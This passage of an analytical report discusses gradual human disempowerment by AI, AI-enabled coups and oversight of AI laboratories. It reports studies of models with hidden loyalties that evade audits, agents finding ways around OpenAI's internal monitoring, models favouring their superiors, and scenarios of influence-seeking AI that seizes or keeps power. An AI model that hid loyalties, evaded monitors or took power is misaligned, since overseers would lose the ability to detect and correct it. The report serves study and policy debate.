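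The request shows a different kind of dependence from the one in Maven. The NSA has long employed many of the world's best codebreakers, but it could respond to these weaknesses only because the private companies that had found them with their own AI models chose to tell the government. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would protect the government only until someone elsewhere found the same weaknesses.

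### What the US and China have said

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

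President Biden and President Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its published account of their meeting. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve every strike, and it left commanders and officials to decide what was appropriate.

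Even if both governments signed the promise Bessent described, it might change little, because it would require only that humans be involved. If Cooper's description of American practice is accurate, a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. A more useful agreement would specify what that person must check before approving a target, such as a recent image of the site, and how long the check should take. Each government could use its own records to test whether it had complied, though neither is likely to show them to the other.

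## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

The Pentagon could plan to replace Claude within six months because rival companies sold similar models. Whole societies might one day be unable to reverse their reliance on AI, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that named the idea. It describes how this could happen without any AI system rebelling or scheming. People hand over jobs and decisions because AI does the work better or more cheaply, until the economy, the state and culture stop responding to what people want. The paper argues that this loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

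### Why institutions serve people

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
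4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies buy political influence.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to feed themselves.

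The least familiar claim is that human work gives people influence. Governments need healthy workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need customers with money. After the Boer War, the British army's trouble finding fit recruits helped persuade Parliament to provide school meals. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Icelandic women stopped working, both at home and in their jobs, and much of the country closed for the day. Iceland's parliament passed a law on equal rights for women and men the following year. The strike would have had less effect if software had answered the telephones and run the banks.

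AI could make human workers less necessary, and competition makes it hard for companies to keep them anyway. Suppose two insurers each settle a million claims a year with equally good software, but one also pays staff $20 a claim, or $20 million a year, to review the decisions. If customers choose by price, that insurer has to cut its reviews, accept lower profits or lose business. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become "agent-only" where AI agents are faster or cheaper than people.

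Competition does not always reward the company that automates most. After Klarna's service got worse, the company promised to rehire people, and the careful insurer would do well if its reviewers caught enough expensive mistakes. The pressure to drop human review is strongest when the software is nearly always right, or when its mistakes hurt someone other than the paying customer. Regulators can also remove the advantage of cutting corners. Large passenger jets still fly with two pilots, although one would be cheaper, because regulators require two of every airline.

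### How dependence feeds itself

Suppose a ministry replaces 1,000 caseworkers with AI agents and saves $60 million a year. In the first month, it could reverse the decision by rehiring them. But if 100 of them retire or settle into other careers each year, and each replacement costs $50,000 to train, the cost of reversing the decision rises by $5 million a year, to $25 million after five years.

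That bill alone would not stop a determined minister. But by then the government has probably spent the annual $60 million on something else, such as a tax cut, and would have to reverse that decision. The ministry also has fewer people who can tell when the agents are wrong, so it has less evidence that it should go back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can trap each other in a similar way. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of the savings lobbying for laws that let it replace more. The government then gets more of its revenue from the company and less from the company's former employees, so it has more reason to listen to the company. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, people may come to see reliance on AI as normal or even admirable, and vote accordingly. All of this would make it harder for voters who wanted to protect jobs by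 law to do so.

There is a little evidence on how AI affects what individuals think. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a chatbot might distort someone's view of reality, replace their judgement of what matters, or lead them to act against their own values. The paper did not count taking a chatbot's advice as a problem in itself, since people also defer to doctors. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

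The researchers connect this to the wider argument by suggesting that if teams of people and AI outcompete people who work alone, the teams' output could spread through the economy even if it reflects human values less well. This seems plausible, but the study measured what might go wrong in conversations, so it can't show whether a whole culture is changing.

### Measurable goals and the production web

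The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the fact that software is easier to train towards a goal that someone can measure. A police force can count reported crimes, for instance, but not the crimes it prevented. An AI system trained to reduce reports might do so by suppressing complaints.

At first, people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to choose the measures too. Christiano expected people to get richer for a while, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

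He also described a more sudden ending. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would behave well in order to gain more of it. They would be helpful until a war or a major cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Or military leaders might give an order and find that it was not carried out.

Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if developers succeed, because AI that faithfully serves a company or ministry will also act on that institution's bad incentives.

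Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had already made a related argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He told stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with each other, because automated partners respond faster. They form a "production web" that can meet all its own needs without any human business. Each company tries to produce more, and together they use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

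Christiano was not convinced, arguing that if each company's AI served its shareholders, the profits would go to people, who would spend them on things people want. Critch replied that organisations that seek only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that also have other goals.

Compound interest illustrates how people could lose influence gradually. Suppose two owners each start with $1 billion and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of what she earns. After 50 years the first has about $117 billion and the second about $11.5 billion, so the first holds 91% of their combined wealth.

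Human owners rarely save everything, because they want to enjoy their money and eventually die. A company without human shareholders, which Argentina's first bill would have allowed, could keep reinvesting forever. But it would take decades to pull far ahead at these rates, and a government could use that time to tax profits that never reach a person. Critch's story therefore needs an explanation of why no government acts, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state offers one.

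### Who pays for the state

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, and owners of capital receive 40 and pay 20%. Then AI raises output to 300 and cuts workers' share to 10%, while the tax rates stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from workers | 18 | 9 |
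| Tax from owners | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 69% | 14% |

Workers' income halves, but the government's revenue more than doubles. A finance minister who looked only at the budget would be delighted.

The government could easily afford to compensate the workers. Their income after tax has fallen from 42 to 21, so making up the loss would cost 21. Revenue has risen by 37, so the government would have 16 left over without raising tax rates. But it now has less financial reason to help them. It would lose only 9 of its 63 units of revenue if workers earned nothing at all, while it could lose 54 if the owners moved their businesses abroad.

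Workers would have less influence as customers too. Their share of all after-tax income would fall from 57% to 9%, so most companies would do better by selling to owners, the government or other companies. In reality, many workers also own some capital through their pensions, which would reduce the loss for those with good pensions but do little for everyone else.

### The comparison with oil states

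Some governments already depend on income that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on the same comparison. They define the curse as powerful people losing their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil and minerals can leave a country worse governed or poorer.

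According to an article from the Carnegie Council, a regime that controls the revenue from oil or diamonds has little incentive to spend on education, training or health, because small groups of foreign experts can extract the oil and unskilled labourers can dig for some diamonds.

Much of the research supports this. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with less democracy. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that Brazilian towns that received royalties from offshore oil reported spending much more, but services and household incomes barely improved. In an experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people led to think about the taxes they paid were keener to monitor their local government than people who thought about windfalls.

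Other researchers doubt that oil is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, comparing each country with its own past, and found no general tendency for resources to make governments more authoritarian. Countries with weak governments may depend on oil because they have failed to build other industries. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil had this effect only from around 1980, after governments had taken over the oil companies and begun collecting most of the profits themselves.

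Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a democracy with competent officials when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. That is encouraging for other established democracies, but Norway also still relied on its workers' labor and taxed them heavily.

The comparison is also misleading if it treats all oil states as poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is roughly right for Venezuela but badly wrong for Saudi Arabia, where citizens have enjoyed free health care, subsidised fuel and many government jobs. Most Saudis do lack a say in who governs them. The Gulf monarchies suggest that people could lose political power and still live comfortably, provided the ruler has enough money and some reason to keep them content.

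AI companies may also be able to shift much of their work to data centres abroad, whereas an oilfield cannot move. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue might therefore have less bargaining power with its main taxpayers than an oil state has. And if the companies kept most of the profits, as foreign oil companies often did before the 1970s, they would get rich rather than government officials.

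### Wages and jobs so far

Labour's share of income has fallen, but it is still far above the 10% in the example. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a share of 53.8% of business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues estimate about 60% of US GDP, but definitions differ, partly because it is hard to say how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Most of the decline came after 2000 but before companies had useful language models, and economists have attributed it partly to trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies.

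Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the approximately 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimated that employment in construction tied to data centres was 319,000 above trend, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

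The layoff count could be too high, because chief executives may blame AI for job cuts rather than admit to poor sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that simply stop hiring. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026).

Young people may feel the effects first. Drago and Laine predict "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring juniors and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found some evidence of the first stage in American payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or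 hours in 11 Danish occupations up to 2024. Both studies predate the agents that now do a day's programming at a time, so they provide little evidence about the jobs those agents might replace.

So far, workers have kept most of their economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about AI that can do nearly all work, so the figures don't refute it, but they do mean that the evidence for its most important step is still mostly theoretical.

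### Votes, shares and loyal advisers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a type of corporation for AI, briefly answers the whole argument by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this. Few of them work or serve in an army, but democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers.

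Pensioners are an imperfect test, because they live among workers who expect to retire and want the pensions to last. Voting also gives people less influence if officials cannot carry out the result. For example, a new government might promise to bring back human caseworkers and then find that nobody could train them. Still, tax revenue alone is a poor guide to what elected politicians will do, and anyone who predicts that politicians will abandon most voters has to explain how those politicians expect to be re-elected.

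The researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that their wages might fall to the cost of running them. A government could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

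But few people own much capital. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares households own. Ownership also depends on courts and governments. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone living on dividends in an economy without jobs could not, so she would need the state to protect her property or keep paying her for the rest of her life.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose out, but he expects power to become concentrated in a small group rather than slip away from everyone. He reasons that the leaders of the main AI powers and companies could ask honest AI advisers what was coming, and are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what it is supposed to is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

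Kulveit replied that formal power does not always bring real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King does not decide how the government spends it. The example only partly supports his argument, because English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If today's leaders resisted as hard, the change would hardly be gradual.

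Loyal AI advisers could help ordinary people too, by reading a 300-page bill for them or warning them that a chatbot was manipulating them. But an adviser that serves one person well cannot always solve a problem that requires everyone to act. It might tell the careful insurer that the whole industry would be better off with human review, but the insurer would still lose customers if it were the only one to keep it. Davidson thinks that AI would make agreements easier to reach and that governments can regulate companies. He is probably right about an insurance market within one country, but rival armies have no common regulator.

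The companies that sell the advisers may also have other aims, such as keeping their customers subscribed, so a lot depends on how faithful the AI is. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger only if AI is somewhat misaligned for a long time, without being hostile. He thinks such mild misalignment is unlikely to last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. But companies might not want to sell perfectly honest AI, even if alignment research made it possible.

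He also asks why handing over decisions would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI manages society well and people are happy. People might reasonably choose that, but they would be unable to change their minds if it went wrong, so they should want very good evidence first.

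### Time to resist

Institutions usually change slowly. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of American factories' power until about 1920, largely because owners had to redesign the factories. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, people will have decades to notice problems and fix them. One reason to wait, according to Davidson, is that people will understand a gradual problem better once it has begun and could use AI to help solve it.

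AI is spreading much faster than electric motors did, because a company can start using a new model through software it already has. Slow institutions can also take a long time to correct mistakes. Australian tribunals rejected Robodebt's calculations for years before the government stopped using them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that could stop the decline. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. American dockworkers struck for three days in 2024, and their next contract restricted automation at ports.

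These examples show that people do resist, but both groups won because their employers still needed them. A writers' strike would achieve much less once studios could make films without writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers are in the best position to bargain now, although most of them currently have little reason to do so.

Resistance could itself cause harm, even before powerful AI exists. Jedlička compares the expectation of such AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Workers who expected to become useless within five years might support drastic measures, and governments that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might take dangerous risks.

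*Gradual Disempowerment* has the most trouble showing that the loss of influence would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation does not prove permanence, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The ministry with 1,000 missing caseworkers would struggle to go back to using human staff, but $25 million and a few difficult years would probably be enough. Its position would be hopeless only if, in addition, no other country or company could supply trained staff, voters no longer cared, or the AI could prevent the change.

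The US Navy provides a small example of an institution restoring a skill. The Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites did the job better. It started again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The Navy still had books that explained the method and people who knew it. Restoring a skill after 50 years would be much harder in an institution that had redesigned everything to work without it.

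### What governments could do

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much people still influence the economy, politics and culture, which would give warning while there was time to act. Labour's share of income is an obvious measure. A more direct test would be for a ministry to switch off its AI for a week and see which services stopped. A bank or hospital could do the same on a smaller scale. The expense and inconvenience of the test would also be a rough measure of how much the organisation depended on AI.

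The law could require a human to make certain decisions, such as whether to dismiss or detain someone. This works best if the list is short, so that reviewers have the time and evidence to disagree with the software. The rule would also have to cover competitors, including those abroad, or companies that followed it would lose business to those that did not.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a wider system of checks and balances that treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. It does not propose making AI a legal person, but treating an AI system as a separate power could still make it easier for its owner to avoid blame. Any such scheme would have to keep the owner responsible.

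Redistribution deals more directly with lost wages. *Position* proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. A flat tax of this kind would favour the largest suppliers. At 10 cents per million tokens, it would add 77% to the average $0.13 price of an open-weight model, but only 14% to the $0.70 price of a closed one. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, though companies that run a model on their own computers might escape either version.

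*How to Count AIs* suggests that taxing AI might do less economic damage than taxing people, who may work less if they keep less of their pay. There is no obvious reason a tax would make AI systems work less. But data centres need investors, who can take their money elsewhere if taxes are too high.

A later government could also repeal the tax or keep the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The cut was deeply unpopular, and he dropped out of the race for re-election two years later. Alaskans kept some of their dividend because they could still punish politicians, so although payments like these help protect people's political power, they also depend on it.

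Kulveit and colleagues also propose limiting AI's ownership of assets and its participation in markets. Such limits would stop an ownerless company from accumulating wealth for 50 years. They would be easy to evade if a person could hold the assets on paper and do whatever the AI recommended, and they would not affect a billionaire who legally owns thousands of AI agents. They are still worth having because refusing AI the right to own property now is much simpler than confiscating a trillion dollars later.

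All these measures are easier for a country to adopt if its rivals do the same. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

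An agreement like this could reduce the pressure to give up human control for fear of falling behind. It would help most in dramatic cases, such as a laboratory that lets AI design its successor without supervision. Gradual disempowerment is harder to ban, because a country could keep a human in charge of every ministry while its officials forgot how to do the work. To prevent this, the agreement would need to cover practical matters such as trained staff, working alternatives to the AI and regular tests without it. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. British companies and ministries may therefore wait some time for binding rules.

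## The warning that a small group could seize a state with AI

People could also lose power to AI within days if a few of them used it to take over a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warned of this in their report *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They use "coup" broadly, to cover a president who breaks the constitution to stay in office as well as a general who sends tanks to the palace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the same danger "human takeover".

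### Fewer people to persuade

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to stop the count, and technicians to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Davidson and his co-authors argue that this need for cooperation has long restrained rulers, and that it would disappear if AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials. The president would then need only the few people who controlled the systems.

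Suppose a plot needs 20 army units, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 36%. If copies of one AI model run all the units, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance stays close to 95%. Having every unit decide the same way would help the public if the model were likely to refuse, because then no unit would move. But a plotter who controlled the model could test beforehand whether it would obey, whereas asking a colonel might get him arrested.

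The report identifies three things that would make a coup easier. One is AI that openly obeys whoever runs an institution. Companies and ministries have innocent reasons to want obedient software, so it may already be in place when a leader decides to break the law. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found a mild version of this in eight frontier models, which favoured the interests of the person they reported to, even at the organisation's expense, although nobody had deliberately made them loyal. But the study was about company investments, and a model that favours a chief executive might still refuse to help arrest a judge.

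A secret loyalty built into an institution's AI would let someone who did not run the institution control that AI. A plotter at an AI laboratory could give a model such a loyalty before an army or a ministry adopted it. If the laboratory used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty might pass to later models too.

Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They might use it to plan, break into computer systems or develop weapons before the rest of the country has comparable AI to defend itself. The head of an AI laboratory is best placed to exploit exclusive access and AI systems' secret loyalties, while a head of state could do a lot with AI that simply obeys orders.

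### Coups since 1950

About half of all coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove a country's leader, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts only military coups and requires ten days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers a wider range of events and a longer period, but the table leaves out the 281 conspiracies on its list.

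| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 (50%) |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 (48%) |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 (54%) |

Albrecht and colleagues found that coups led by officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for coups led by other officers. Senior officers find it easier to coordinate, and they can make the outcome look settled. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose work Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises, argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that almost everyone in the military is already on their side, which is why they used to seize the main radio station.

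AI that obeyed its superiors would therefore help the people who already have the best chance of seizing power. It would also protect dictators from their own junior officers. In the same data, coups by officers outside the elite roughly doubled a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy, while coups by insiders had no significant effect.

Even if AI helps coup plotters, their success rate may not rise. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify "the risk of hanging", so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. If AI improved everyone's prospects, plotters might act sooner and more often, and about half of attempts would still fail.

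These figures also leave out some of the most relevant cases. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 events in which leaders seized extra power, because nobody was trying to remove the leader. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, attempted something similar on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly.

Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the assembly voted to end martial law within two and a half hours, according to Just Security. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes how soldiers and police carried out their illegal orders "half-heartedly" and some actively resisted. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives lower-ranking soldiers much of the credit. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026.

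The law alone would not have been enough. In 1952 the assembly passed the same kind of resolution, and President Syngman Rhee ignored it. Not everyone refused Yoon's orders in 2024. The national police chief carried them out although he knew they were unlawful, and the Constitutional Court later removed the chief for it, Newsday reported. Yoon still failed because people further down, the ones AI would replace, didn't do what he needed.

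### Which conditions exist in late 2026

Exclusive access to advanced AI already exists in a mild form. In early December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). In October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index of model ability while only selected users had access to it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A result in topology wouldn't help anyone seize a state, but the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government might have been useful to someone who kept them secret.

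Laboratories also use their best models internally with little outside scrutiny. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warned that some staff could have privileged access to systems unknown to the public, and that a company might accumulate power undetected. The paper reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that most of the definitions of "deploy" could cover a company's own use of its AI. Regulators may therefore have more authority over internal use than they realise, though a company would probably dispute that authority in court.

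A plotter who needed an army today would have to persuade human soldiers, because armies still depend on people. The AI system Maven speeds up American targeting, but officers approve the strikes. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves for the last stretch to a target, but people launch and repair them. General-purpose models are still unreliable at controlling robots. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, according to Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

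*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments on models that covertly favoured a particular politician. Outside tests could not reliably detect this loyalty when the testers did not know whom it served. Even when they did know, standard tests exposed it in at most 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. The models were much smaller than frontier models, and the loyalty was narrow, whereas a broader one might be easier to notice. Still, the results are evidence against testing a model only from outside.

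No model on the market is known to have a secret loyalty designed for a coup, but one has shown a cruder form of favouritism. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. They found out within days because Grok displayed its searches. Someone planning a coup would presumably hide a model's loyalty more carefully.

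### What could stop a plotter

A plotter with the best model would face rivals with models nearly as good, because laboratories keep overtaking each other and the best open-weight models are only some months behind. Other countries can also intervene. ADF Magazine reported that a 2025 coup attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and Nigeria's air force stepped in. But no neighbour could do the same in the United States or China, where most of the strongest models are. A lead of a few months may also be long enough, since a coup can take a few days, but that depends on how much more the leading model can do.

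Rival suppliers are an even weaker check on a head of state, because a president could look for the one laboratory that would help. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal within hours.

Software also depends on physical things that people can withhold. Data centres need electricity, drones need fuel and ammunition, and someone has to guard the buildings. This is a strong objection to a coup by three people with laptops, but a weaker one if AI only reduces the number of helpers a plotter needs. Suppose one soldier in 20 would follow an illegal order. A plot that needs all 10,000 soldiers in a garrison will fail, but if AI reduces the number needed to 500, the plotter may find enough who are willing.

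Ruling is harder than seizing power. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for only three days. A new government needs people to pay taxes, go to work and obey its courts, and other states may refuse to recognise it. Legitimacy helps with all of this, but some regimes have lasted for decades with very little of it. And if AI did much of the country's work, strikes would do less damage, as in the argument about gradual loss of influence.

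Finally, the AI might refuse, or take power for itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power it seized. This might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already risk execution.

### Rules that tell models to refuse

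Anthropic tries to train its AI model, Claude, to refuse to take part in a power grab. The constitution it uses in training, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It compares Claude's refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's main public models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a plotter would probably prefer one of those.

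Other companies put more weight on obedience. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model can accept shutdown and still refuse to help with a coup, but a plotter could shut down the model that refused and switch to one that would help.

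A published rule lets outsiders test whether a model behaves as its maker promised, and it gives employees grounds to object if someone orders them to train an exception into the model. But the rule cannot itself detect a plot, so it works only if the model does. Yoon claimed his decree used a power that South Korea's constitution gives its president. A model asked to judge the whole decree might have concluded that this claim was false, but a request to draw up a police duty roster that evening would have looked ordinary.

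A model that refused too readily would also cause trouble. Governments sometimes need to declare real emergencies, and an official who cannot get help in one will look for a more obedient model. Hegseth's complaint about a supplier's "veto" was partly about this kind of refusal.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

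Inspectors like these can find problems that no customer could. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

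Access to a model's training data and internal workings would also help inspectors detect secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger note that earlier researchers had recovered hidden objectives by examining a model's internals after questioning the model directly had failed. Inspectors could also ask who may use an unreleased model and whether anyone can switch off the record of its use.

But inspectors can examine only what they know about. Six people could miss a secret project at a company with thousands of employees, particularly if the company's leaders were running it. They also cannot monitor a model once an army has installed it on a classified network, where even Anthropic cannot see what Claude is doing. And they work slowly. A report that appears after weeks of testing and redaction might expose preparations for a coup, but the South Korean assembly had only a few hours to respond to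 one. Inspectors would need permission to immediately warn someone outside the company.

### Three bills in Congress

Both companies let the inspectors in voluntarily, but a law could require such access. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

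Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might learn about a risk but have no rule to enforce. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so an examiner might catch a hidden loyalty before millions of people used the model. Approval before release would do much less to prevent exclusive access, because a plotter would have no reason to release the model.

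The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the problem because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models that the public never sees. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this would not cover a model that helps its owner take over a ministry, because the owner intended it to. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

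All three bills would protect the country better against a seizure of power by an AI laboratory than against one by a president. The Commerce Department answers to the president, who could tell the department's regulator to ignore a plot in the White House, or to block a model because it refused illegal orders. The government has already tried to punish one company for limiting what the military could do with its model. If the evaluators also had to report to Congress and the courts, they could warn people the president cannot dismiss.

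## Machine rule in fiction and in forecasts

Most people first come across the idea of machine rule in stories where robots rise up and fight. These stories differ a lot in how the machines get their power, and in several famous ones, people hand over most of it before the fighting starts.

### Revolt and war

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921, introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers made of flesh and blood that a company sells by the million. People stop working, and then they stop having children. Helena, the general manager's wife, pities the robots and persuades the company's physiologist, Dr Gall, to make some of them more like humans. The robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

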